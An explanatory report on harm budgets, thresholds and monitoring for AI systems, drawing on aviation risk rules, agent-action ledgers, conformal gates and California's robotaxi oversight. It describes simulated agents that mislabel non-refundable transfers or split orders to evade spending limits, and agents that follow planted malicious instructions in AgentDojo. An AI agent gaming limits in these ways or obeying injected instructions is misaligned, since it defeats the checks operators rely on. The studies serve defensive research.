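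If each crash counts as one weighted event, the projection was 750 times the guideline, so the software plainly needed a fix. But the 15 projected crashes were spread over decades of flying by thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing hadn't yet built, so the risk over the next few months was much smaller.

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a budget could permit the flights. Suppose the projection covered 5,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years, so that the rate is one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. A fleet of 350 aircraft would then have 0.035 expected crashes a year. With 180 people on each aircraft, that is 6.3 expected deaths a year, so the fleet would take nearly six months to reach 3 expected deaths, the FAA's guideline at the time for the repair period. The risk to each passenger would be about 3 in 100 million per flight hour, also below the FAA's guideline.

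On these numbers, the chance of another crash in the next four and a half months was about 1%. A crash did happen in that time, and the most likely explanation is that the estimate was far too low. The estimate depends heavily on how often pilots respond correctly to a confusing emergency, which is hard to predict. If they fail five times as often as the analysts assume, the risk is five times as high and the budget lasts about five weeks.

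The same fleet would have used up a budget of 1 expected death, as in the draft handbook, in about two months, which would have forced a decision before the second crash. Boeing might not have finished the software by then, in which case the FAA would have had to ground the fleet or knowingly exceed its guideline.

Exceeding the guideline has no automatic consequence. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft type, and the method neither contains nor should contain a fixed threshold for doing so. The handbook likewise says that its guidelines don't limit or compel action. This discretion lets the FAA respond to dangers that the calculation leaves out, but it also lets aircraft keep flying after the budget is used up.

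### Criticisms and the draft revision

The National Academies committee considered the method's basic structure reasonable, including its definitions of risk and use of causal chains, but objected to how the FAA uses the results. The agency compares a single best estimate with the guideline and largely ignores how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a defect with an estimated fleet risk of 0.015 would pass even if the plausible range ran from 0.003 to 0.08. The committee suggested that when the range crosses the guideline, the FAA should collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backup systems.

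The committee also found no guidance on when or how to add up the risks from other defects on the same type of aircraft. Ten defects at 0.019 each would all pass, although together they would come to 0.19. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give every known bug its own harm budget without tracking the total.

There was no documented process for independent review either. After the method's developer retired, the FAA had only one expert on it left. The guidelines relied on accident data from 2002 to 2006.

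In 2025 the FAA drafted a replacement for the 2011 handbook. The FAA's draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, would adopt the new handbook and cancel the old policy. Neither draft would have the force of law.

The new handbook partly addresses the criticism about uncertainty. When engineers must rely on judgement, it recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for the doubtful inputs, especially if the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. But it says such studies work best when they vary only one or two inputs, and it forbids deliberately cautious estimates because they could divert staff from more dangerous defects.

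A best estimate works well for ranking defects but poorly for guaranteeing that a risk stays below a limit. For a failure that has never occurred, the handbook divides 0.693 by the number of hours flown, which gives the rate that would have had an even chance of producing no failures. A rate more than four times as high would still have had a 5% chance of producing none. On the committee's point about adding up risks, the draft explains how to combine the risks from different outcomes of one defect and from different parts of a fleet, but not from separate defects.

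### Budgets for software agents

An agent can take thousands of actions a day, so software has to keep track of the harm budget. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) adapts a method from insurance. Before the agent acts, a program outside the agent cautiously estimates how much worse the action could turn out than a fixed safe alternative. If the estimate fits within what remains of the budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program can substitute the safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund for a human to approve or recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out.

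These alternatives are less disruptive than a complete stop when the budget runs out. The program also fixes the amount that separates small refunds from large ones. Otherwise, an operator with plenty of money in reserve could relabel large refunds as small.

The right size for a reserve depends heavily on the agent's job. Chen compared database changes, customer-service refunds, and recorded retail and airline transactions. The reserve that allowed half of the agents' consequential actions to go ahead ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference. A regulator therefore couldn't sensibly set one budget for all agents.

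### A guarantee and its condition

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested a budget for a single agent that completes a task in 20 steps. For each proposed action, their program multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the harm the error would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then lets the action run directly, has software verify it, tries it in an isolated copy of the system, or asks a human to approve it. An optional ledger follows this rule:

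run the action directly only if charges so far + new charge ≤ B

B is the budget for the total estimated harm of actions that run directly. If the next action would push the total over B, the program escalates it to one of the checks.

The ledger provably keeps total expected harm from direct actions at or below B if each action's charge is at least its true expected harm, given everything known when the program decides. Total expected harm then can't exceed total charges, which the ledger keeps at or below B. The actions don't have to be independent, because expected values add either way.

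In the simulation, the condition failed for 54% of direct actions. The proof requires each charge to be an upper limit, but the simulation used best estimates, which are too low about half of the time. Direct actions did 10% more harm than the budget allowed when the budget was 0.04, and 2% more when it was 0.08. The ledger also left out actions that went wrong despite a check, which caused about half of all the harm.

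The budget made the agent more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compared versions that spent the same computing effort on checks, and found at least one seriously harmful error in 11.82% of tasks with the budget and 7.02% without it. The budget tended to run out late in a task, after which the program checked even harmless actions such as file searches. Because the total effort was fixed, this left less for checking dangerous actions, and the share of actions that went to a human fell from 8.7% to 4.3%.

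The result shows that a ledger is a poor way to decide which actions to check, because whether an action gets checked depends on what came before it. The version without a ledger compared the harm a check would prevent with the cost of the check, regardless of the order. An operator could use that rule for everyday decisions and keep a budget as a backstop. The result doesn't show that budgets always increase harm. The simulation assumed how well each check works, and safety might have improved if the operator had paid for the extra checks instead of taking them from elsewhere.

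### One budget for many agents

A budget has a clearer advantage when many agents share a risk. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company that can tolerate losing $250,000 in a trading day. Each of its 50 purchasing agents may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. When a supplier's price jumps, every agent reasonably decides to buy at once.

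Every order complied with the agents' individual limits, yet the company exceeded its overall loss limit in all 300 runs. Losses averaged 2.4 times the overall limit, or about $600,000. The individual limits were safe with 10 agents, but with 1,000 agents losses reached 48 times the overall limit, or $12 million.

The proposed solution is a shared ledger that the agents can't alter. For each order, it charges the loss that would probably remain after cancellations and refunds. The company loses 25% of an order's price on average, but the ledger charges 52% to be cautious, since the actual loss exceeds that only 5% of the time. Before approving an order, the ledger reserves the charge against the budgets of the agent, its group and the whole company. If the agent cancels the order, the reservation can be released.

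With the shared budget, the company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs. Losses averaged about 48% of the limit because, at a charge of 52% of order value, a $250,000 budget allows about $480,000 of orders, which lose about $120,000 on average.

Staying this safe meant refusing many orders. All routine orders before the price jump went through, but only 14% of the orders during the burst did. Afterwards, even routine orders had to wait until the budget renewed. Some refusals were unavoidable. Routine orders would use about 40% of the company's limit and the burst another 200%, so even a company that knew every loss in advance could have admitted only about 30% of the burst. Much of the remaining shortfall came from caution about the size of losses. Doubling the budget would admit more orders, but the company would then exceed its limit in up to 33% of runs.

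Better rules for dividing the budget allowed more orders to be completed. When one group of agents misbehaved and used up the shared budget, an innocent group completed only 48% of its orders. Limiting the misbehaving group to 60% of the budget raised the innocent group's completion rate to 89%. Letting a human approve up to 50 extra orders per period brought the share of orders completed after the burst to 93%. This extra allowance added $75,000 of exposure, which the company recorded separately as a risk it had chosen to take.

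A shared budget is also harder to evade. In one simulated attack, agents split a $1.5 million transfer into many orders small enough to pass their individual limits, and all of it went through. The ledger let through only $459,000, no matter how finely the agents split the transfer, because small orders use up the same budget as large ones. But when the budget renewed over three periods, agents that paced their orders got 72% of them through.

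### Wrong prices and linked losses

The ledger can guarantee only that the charges stay within the budget. Whether actual losses also stay within it depends on how well the charges estimate them. When Mohammadi halved the charges, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs and the ledger gave no warning. When the charges were four times too high, the agents could complete only 5% of the work they proposed, measured by value, which any manager would notice. Charges should therefore err on the high side, because undercharging goes unnoticed.

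Agents can also cause undercharging deliberately. In another test, dishonest agents labelled non-refundable transfers as refundable, which lowered the charge for each one. They moved $1 million, and the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. To prevent this, the proposed ledger assigns the label itself, using records of which tool the agent called. If it can't identify an action, it charges the highest rate that could apply.

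Linked losses break the guarantee even when everyone is honest. Charging 52% for orders that lose 25% on average leaves a large margin when there are many independent orders, because good and bad outcomes mostly cancel out, but not when one event makes all the orders go badly. For example, the price jump might also lead suppliers to refuse refunds, so that the company recovers 25% instead of 75%. Orders worth $480,000 would then lose $360,000, although the ledger would still show a charge of only $250,000. In the simulation, this kind of change led to overspending in 59% of runs.

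The ledger could raise its charges when the price jumps, but it would have to do so very quickly. In a burst lasting 50 time steps, a five-step delay still led to overspending in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than never reacting.

Agents probably do act together often enough for this to matter. The study examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Which consequential action an agent took depended mostly on the task, not the agent. When a tester planted one malicious instruction where many agents would read it, an average of 84% took the same outside action. The runs are evidence of shared behaviour but not of shared losses, so they support only part of the simulation's assumptions.

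A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. If the company saw every loss immediately, it lost 1.03 times its limit. If losses took 50 steps to appear, it lost 2.2 times its limit, nearly as much as with individual limits alone, because the agents had placed most of the damaging orders before the breaker tripped.

Counting realised harm can therefore work well when each harm is small and immediately visible, but not for a delayed diagnosis or a leaked database, where the damage may take months to appear. The breaker also needs no estimate of future harm, so it is a useful backup to a budget that deducts estimated harm in advance.

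### Limits on the total and on each moment

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit on total harm into training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The constrained version also gives it a cost for each unsafe event and looks for the behaviour that solves this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

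Here d is the limit on average cost. One common method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Training raises the penalty while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below d.

Unlike a running budget, this limit applies to the average over many attempts, so a delivery robot trained this way doesn't necessarily become more careful after five collisions in one morning. As Mohammadi points out, the limit also covers one agent's training, so it can't keep a fleet's combined harm within a budget.

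A system can meet a limit on total harm and still be very dangerous at particular moments. Suppose the robot is allowed at most one expected collision per 1,000 trips. It could meet that limit by taking a 0.1% risk on every trip, or by driving perfectly on 999 trips and straight into a crowd on the last. A running budget allows much the same thing, because an operator with the full budget left can use most of it on one very dangerous action.

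The aviation rules deal with this by limiting the risk at each moment as well as the total. The European cut-off is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the FAA bans commercial passenger flights above 10⁻⁵. The robot's designers could likewise forbid any trip with more than a 1% chance of a collision, however much of the budget remained. The robot would then have to go around the crowd or wait for it to clear.

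## Measuring harm well enough to enforce a threshold

Enforcing a threshold or a budget requires a trustworthy estimate of harm. Before deployment, an operator can use test cases with known outcomes to set the conditions for release. After deployment, the evidence comes from real harm, but reports of it arrive late, miss many cases and often don't establish whether the AI system caused it.

### Choosing a gate setting before release

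An operator can't just set a gate's cut-off at the acceptable harm rate, because a risk score of 0.05 doesn't necessarily mean a 5% chance of harm. Conformal risk control offers a way to choose the cut-off even if the scores are inaccurate. The operator collects cases with known outcomes, called calibration data, and picks the loosest cut-off that keeps the estimated harm on those cases within a target.

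Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply the method to AI agents that operate a phone, where one wrong tap can send money or expose private photos. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke from 0 to 1. If the score is at or below the cut-off, the action runs. Otherwise another model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or abort. The operator picks the highest cut-off for which

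(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration actions, k is the number of harmful ones that the gate would let through, and α is the target. Suppose an operator has 99 calibration actions, 8 of them harmful, and a target of 5%:

| Cut-off | Harmless actions allowed (of 91) | Harmful actions allowed (of 8) | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 75 | 2 | 3% |
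| 0.6 | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 89 | 6 | 7% |

Of these four settings, the operator should choose 0.6. A setting of 0.4 would also meet the target but would block nine additional harmless actions.

The formula adds 1 to count the next, unseen action as if it were harmful and allowed, so the chosen cut-off would let through at most 5 harmful actions out of 100 (the 99 calibration actions and the next one). If the next action is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is both harmful and allowed is at most 5%.

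The "equally likely" condition is called exchangeability. It holds if new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases, so their order carries no information. It fails if an app changes its layout or attackers learn what the gate misses. Feng and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: weighting each calibration case to reflect current use. If banking apps supply 10% of the calibration cases but 30% of real use, each banking case counts three times. Weighting can't help with an app missing from the calibration data.

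The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and future cases, so a particular deployment can exceed the target. Feng and colleagues describe the target as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their formula divides the number of harmful actions by the number of all proposals, including blocked ones. If the gate lets half of the proposals run, a 1% target allows up to 2% of the actions that run to be harmful.

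Strict targets need a lot of data, and someone has to label every case as harmful or harmless. With n calibration cases, the estimate can't fall below 1/(n + 1), even if the gate lets no harmful case through. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 cases, a 0.01% target needs at least 9,999, and a limit of 5 per million, like the one in earlier examples, needs at least 199,999.

CORA's test results show that a system can meet its harm target without reducing harm. On 150 deliberately risky phone tasks, its harm rate was 4.37%, while AutoGLM, an agent running without the gate, had a rate of 3.58%. But CORA handled 79.8% of the tasks correctly, against AutoGLM's 44.4%, and it rarely interrupted ordinary tasks unnecessarily. People wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

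### Harm per step and harm per task

A gate can keep the harm rate per action low while a large share of tasks end in harm. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *G-CARB* with a simple construction. Suppose every task takes 100 actions, and in 30% of tasks the last action leaks private data. If no other action does harm, the harm rate per action is 1% in those tasks and zero in the rest, so every task meets a 1% limit.

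The same thing happened with recorded runs from AgentDojo, where hidden instructions are meant to misdirect an AI agent. Yu and colleagues built a gate that limited harm per action to 5%. For one model, the measured rate was 2.7% per action, but 13.3% of tasks involved harm, the same as with no gate. The gate was their own simplified version of the approach, not CORA itself.

Labels on single actions can also miss harm that depends on a sequence. Reading a private certificate is harmless, and so is copying a line from it into a note. Emailing that note to an outsider is a leak only because of those earlier steps.

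Yu and colleagues instead apply the formula to whole tasks. They replay each recorded task until the gate would have stopped it, and count the task as harmful if any harm occurred before that point. Exchangeability then has to hold only between tasks, so the actions within a task can depend on each other in any way. The minimum number of cases stays the same, but each case is now a complete task, so a 1% target needs at least 99 complete tasks.

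With a 5% target per task, one gate of this kind cut the share of harmful tasks from 13.3% to 3.5%. It also stopped 51.5% of all tasks, and the share that the agent completed without help fell from 43.6% to 16.8%. Another model did harm in 22.5% of tasks without a gate, and a gate of the same design stopped 99% of its tasks. Calibration can find the loosest setting that meets a target, but if the risk score separates harmful from harmless tasks poorly, that setting may block nearly all of them.

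### Proving that harm is rare

A regulator may want evidence that the system's true harm rate is below the threshold, whatever method the operator used to set its gate. If the rate is p per use, the chance of no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a harm-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

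This is the rule of three. Showing that a system causes fewer than 5 serious harms per million uses takes 600,000 uses without one.

For road deaths, the rule gives the 222 million death-free miles mentioned earlier, three times the average American distance per death. Showing that a car is five times as safe as average would take 1.1 billion death-free miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, used a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, close to the distance that seemed impractical to test in 2016.

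A car twice as safe as the average can easily fail this test, because it has a 22% chance of driving 222 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to 351 million miles, and two raise it to 466 million. To give such a car an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would have to plan for about 1.4 billion miles and accept up to a dozen deaths.

Regulators therefore can't rely on pre-release test mileage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company has to drive an ordinary-sized car 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before deploying it commercially. Even if nobody is injured in 50,000 miles, the injury-crash rate could be as high as 60 per million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers in San Francisco. Most of the evidence has to come from the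 safety case, which California also requires.

### Watching for a rising harm rate

Once a system is in service, the operator or regulator can keep checking whether its harm rate exceeds the limit, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a system runs exactly at its limit and a regulator tests each month's figures at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Retesting the running total each month gives fewer false alarms, because the totals overlap, but a false alarm is still certain if the checks continue long enough.

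A sequential test corrects for this. Suppose the limit is 5 serious harms per million uses and the regulator wants to catch systems that cause 10. The test uses a score that starts at 1:

1. Each harm doubles the score, because a harm is twice as likely at a rate of 10 as at a rate of 5.
2. Every 200,000 uses multiply the score by 0.37, because a period without harm is less likely at the higher rate.
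3. If the score reaches 20, the regulator investigates.

After k harms in n million uses, the score is 2^k × e^(−5n). If 3 harms occur in the first 200,000 uses, the score is 2.9. Three more in the next 200,000 raise it to 8.7, and another three in the 200,000 after that raise it to 25.5, which triggers the alarm. By then the system has caused 9 harms in 600,000 uses, compared with the 3 expected at the limit.

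For a system exactly at the limit, the expected score is always 1. The chance that its score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it, and in this case is about 4%. A system that causes 10 harms per million uses sets off the alarm after about 1.7 million uses on average, having caused about 17 harms. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 100 would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1% or less, but detection would take about 2.5 million uses.

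This version of the test is slow to notice a system that becomes dangerous later. Suppose software causes 2 harms per million for its first 5 million uses, and then a faulty update raises the rate to 10. By then the score is so close to zero that the alarm would take another 11 million uses, and about 110 harms. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, which turns the test into a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. False alarms then become certain in the long run, but they can still be rare:

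| True rate per million uses | Average use before an alarm | Harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 billion | 4,400 |
| 5 | 14 million | 70 |
| 10 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 20 | 340,000 | 7 |

These figures assume that harms occur independently. Even if they do, the test needs about a dozen harms to detect that a system is causing harm at twice its limit, which is too many if each harm is a death. Sequential tests are more useful for frequent, less serious events that tend to precede deaths, such as minor collisions or dosing errors that a nurse catches in time.

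### Deciding what to count

Much of the difficulty in any such test lies in counting the harms. One problem is attribution, or deciding which harms the system caused. Counting only crashes that were legally the software's fault would leave out many in which another car hit the autonomous vehicle from behind. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites research that 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. The software was a cause of some of them. After several such crashes, federal investigators looked into unnecessary hard braking by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and closed the case when Cruise recalled and corrected its software. Counting every crash, as Waymo does, and comparing the total with that of human drivers is therefore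 safer.

Under-reporting can make a dangerous system look safe. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. A regulator who relied on complaints would have seen a small fraction of the stops. Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) mostly learned of stranded cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report these stops every quarter.

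If only half of all harms are reported, a record of n uses with no reported harm supports an upper bound of 6/n on the harm rate instead of 3/n. A change in reporting can also be mistaken for a change in safety. If hospitals go from reporting 20% of errors to 60%, the count triples even though patients are no worse off. A regulator who restricts the system in response gives hospitals a reason to stop reporting.

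People can also manipulate severity grades. If a serious injury counts as 0.1 and a minor one as 0.01, moving 30 borderline injuries from "minor" to "serious" adds 2.7 to the total, nearly as much as three deaths. The people who grade injuries should therefore follow written definitions and shouldn't know how much of the harm budget remains.

Operators also have to decide whether to restart counts after a model update. They should restart the counts used for calibration. The guarantee proved by Yu and colleagues requires that the scoring method stay fixed from calibration onward and that new tasks resemble the old ones, so an update that changes how the agent behaves can invalidate the old gate setting.

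Restarting the other counts would make the limit easy to avoid. If a company replaced its software every 300,000 uses, no version would run long enough to show a rate below 5 per million, but a version at twice the limit would also rarely run long enough to set off the alarm. The company could even release an update whenever its score got close to 20. The operator should keep one score for each version and another for the whole service, and act on an alarm from either. Because an update doesn't undo anyone's injury, it gives no reason to restart a harm budget.

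### Harm that builds up gradually

Some harm consists of many small effects that nobody would report as an incident. A doctor who relies on software for years may become worse at reading scans, and no single missed tumour would prove it. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker propose monitoring such harm with an estimate they call P(harm). It is the probability, for a specific clinical task and model version, that a patient encounter involving AI is followed by an adverse outcome of at least a set severity within a set time. Independent reviewers assess the encounters, and the estimate accounts for how ill the patients were.

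The proposal covers disagreements between AI and clinicians over complex patients, excessive trust in AI advice, the loss of clinical skills (or failure to acquire them), and bad advice from consumer triage tools. It also covers failures that affect many hospitals at once because they share a vendor or underlying model. A hospital that spotted a worsening trend could recalibrate the software, retrain it or return to an earlier version.

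P(harm) doesn't measure the harm AI causes, as Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker acknowledge, because ill patients often have bad outcomes anyway. If 3% of patients return to hospital within a month of an AI-assisted visit, the software may have caused all, some or none of those returns. To find out, a hospital would need a large, valid comparison group. It would need about 27,000 encounters with AI and as many without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 2.6%. Few hospitals could have that many cases independently reviewed for one tool, so hospitals would have to pool their data and use the same definitions.

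Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker present the causes they list as hypotheses to monitor, because the evidence for them is early and much of it comes from past records or invented cases. Loaiza-Bonilla holds equity in two companies he co-founded and is chief medical AI officer of one of them.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continuously from a system's behaviour, without waiting for confirmed harm. They define risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. CENTRY predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the difference, rather than directly observed harm, to update estimates of hidden risk in the system's data, hardware and models. If the estimate for one of these gets too high, CENTRY changes how the system uses it.

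Surprise is an imperfect substitute for harm, though, because software that gives every child an adult dose behaves predictably, and a redesigned menu may be surprising but harmless. Records that link behaviour to known causes can help train CENTRY, but they are optional. CENTRY divides risk into data, hardware and models, which leaves out human oversight and the setting in which people use the system. Banerjee and Raju call this division a first approximation. Their mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and they give an illustrative example but don't test CENTRY in real use. Its estimates may help people decide what to investigate, but they aren't yet a sound basis for calculating how much of a harm budget has been used.

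Banerjee and Raju also describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, a more direct approach by other researchers. It combines a small number of verified outcomes with many machine-generated labels, and still limits the rate of false alarms. This would suit medicine, where expert review is the main expense.

### Triggers that miss cumulative harm

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could supply some of the missing data, but most are designed for single events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases called for escalation, two called for an alert, and three were dismissed.

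The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. Two cases of cumulative harm qualified only because the criteria group incidents with a common cause. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but there were millions. California's SB 53 law sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and has no rule for adding incidents together. But EU financial firms must combine computer failures that share a root cause.

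Grouping incidents didn't fully solve the problem of severity. Gomez and colleagues report that the image case and a case of psychological harm from chatbots warranted escalation, though neither reached the "severe" level in any one category under the numerical definitions. Both were moderate in several categories, and the scale had no way to add these up. Severity weights would allow that, but people would have to agree on how much weight to give harms such as humiliation or emotional dependence.

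With chatbots, there isn't even a distinct incident to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would presumably have had these problems without ChatGPT, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether ChatGPT made them worse. A trigger based on the presence of harm would also always be active.

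One recommendation is to borrow a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses rise above a set tolerance. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, measure each one continuously and report unusual increases. This would detect increases in harm, but if a product is already doing too much harm when measurement begins, a steady rate would never trigger a response, so regulators would also need an absolute limit.

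Most of the data needed for either kind of limit don't exist. Developers publish occasional snapshots and use different definitions, so nobody can combine their figures or establish a reliable baseline. Developers can see dangerous use of their systems but often not the injuries that follow, while hospitals and police see injuries but not the conversations that led to them. Developers also have the least incentive to report what they see. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory, and that regulators need shared definitions and data before they can design useful triggers. Ten hand-picked cases can illustrate how current laws miss harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

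### From investigation to suspension

When the evidence of harm is weak, a regulator needs responses milder than a ban. California lacked them in its early dealings with robotaxi companies. In October 2021 a test vehicle from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare software error and accepted the company's fix for the three affected vehicles.

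In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit, so at first it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

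The DMV suspended Cruise because a severe crash revealed a dangerous behaviour and officials had reason to think the company was hiding it, not because a harm rate crossed a limit. Since a regulator gets most of its data from the company, misleading evidence undermines every other measurement.

California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out a range of responses:

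| Response | Typical grounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | An incident, a police notice or a credible public report | The company supplies details such as video, location and software version |
| Restriction | A problem that doesn't require full suspension | The DMV limits the fleet, area, hours or driving conditions, or requires a person in the vehicle |
| Suspension or revocation after 30 days' notice | An unreasonable risk, misleading information or failure to answer a request | The company can ask for a hearing before the order takes effect |
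| Immediate suspension or revocation | An imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information or an open recall of the driving software | The order applies at once, and the DMV holds a hearing within 21 days of a request |

The DMV can also impose restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard. An immediate suspension for a recall covers only the recalled vehicles. To get a restriction or suspension lifted, a company must show how it dealt with the problem.

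Some restrictions reduce the number of crashes without reducing the crash rate. Halving a fleet halves the expected number of crashes per day but leaves the rate per mile unchanged, and evidence about that rate then accumulates half as fast. Keeping the cars off roads or out of weather where they fail lowers the rate.

Companies must now send the DMV crash reports and quarterly mileage, which are enough to calculate crash rates. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. But the notices carry no set penalty, and after a traffic stop the DMV depends on the company to forward them.

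The grounds for restriction or suspension don't include a harm rate or a number of injuries. The DMV has to judge what counts as an unreasonable risk, which lets it respond to unusual events but makes its decisions hard to predict. It could add numerical thresholds by using the sequential score in its original form, without resets to 1. A score of 5 could prompt a request for information, 20 a restriction and 100 a suspension. For a system exactly at its limit, the chances of ever reaching these scores are at most 20%, 5% and 1%, so the harshest response would be the least likely to be a mistake. A system at twice its limit would reach them after about 1 million, 1.7 million and 2.5 million uses.

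Cruise's October crash would have barely changed a score like this, because it caused only one serious injury. Some events should therefore lead to action whatever the score. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox, and propose the same treatment for AI that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon. For driverless cars, such events could include dragging a pedestrian and withholding evidence of a crash.

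## What strict thresholds cost, and who sets them

A harm budget can increase harm if whatever replaces the AI system is more dangerous. Suppose a system causes 0.5 serious harms per million uses, and the people who would otherwise do the work cause 1 per million. A budget of 5 harms lasts 10 million uses on average. If humans then take over the next 10 million uses, they cause about 10 harms instead of the 5 the system would have caused. The budget has added 5 expected harms, which don't appear in the system's record because humans caused them.

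The general formula is

added harm = uses handed over × (human rate − system's rate)

Switching the system off reduces harm only if the system is more dangerous than its replacement. If the system is safer, a stricter budget causes more harm because the replacement does more of the work. With 20 million uses a year, a budget of 5 harms adds about 5 harms a year, and a budget of 2 adds about 8. The harms that used up the budget don't change this, because switching the system off can't undo them. If nobody takes over the work, as with the purchase orders blocked by agent budgets, the comparison is with leaving the work undone.

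The result depends on the comparator. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven ones, entirely because the new cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. People driving the same new cars would be safer than the software. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of the brakes hides the harm that the software adds. If humans with the same equipment caused only 0.4 harms per million uses, giving them the next 10 million uses instead of the software would prevent 1 harm. But if in practice they would go back to their old cars, the right comparator is still 1 harm per million uses.

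### When the harm rate is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator knows the system's harm rate. Suppose instead that there's an 80% chance that the rate is 0.25 per million and a 20% chance that it's 1.5. The average is still 0.5. The table shows the expected harm over 20 million uses:

| Policy | Rate known to be 0.5 | Rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do all the work | 20 | 20 |
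| System runs without a budget | 10 | 10 |
| System shuts down at the fifth harm | 15 | 10.4 |
| Regulator reviews the system at the fifth harm | 10 | 8.6 |

Automatic shutdown adds far fewer harms on average when the rate is uncertain, because it also stops the dangerous version. Shutdown reduces that version's harms from 30 to about 22. Some regulators might accept 0.4 extra harms on average for that protection.

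Review does better because reviewers consider how quickly the harms occurred. If the first five harms came within 5.7 million uses, the system's expected rate is above the human rate and people should take over. Otherwise, the system should continue. The table assumes that the system keeps running during the review. Suspending it for a million uses would add half a harm if its rate is 0.5.

Correlated failures make the budget more likely to run out early. Suppose faulty updates cause all the harm, and on average one update per 10 million uses harms five people at once. The average rate is still 0.5 harms per million uses, but the chance that the budget runs out within 5 million uses rises from 11% to 39%. The first faulty update uses up the whole budget, so the budget can't prevent any of those five harms.

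The right response then depends on whether the fault is still present. While the faulty software is running, its harm rate may be far above the human rate, and the operator should stop it immediately, even if some of the budget remains. Once engineers have removed the fault, the system may be safer than its average suggests, and keeping it off would then do more harm than in the original example. Koopman and Widen note that a power cut or an overloaded mobile network could also disrupt hundreds of automated cars at once, because they all run the same software.

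### Harm concentrated in one group

A budget for total harm can hide a serious risk to a minority. Suppose one use in ten of a hospital system involves a child, and the system learned mostly from adult patients. It causes 3 harms per million uses for children and 0.22 for adults, while humans cause 1 for both. Over 10 million uses, the expected harms are:

| Who does the work | Children harmed | Adults harmed | Total |
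|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for everyone | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| The system for everyone | 3 | 2 | 5 |
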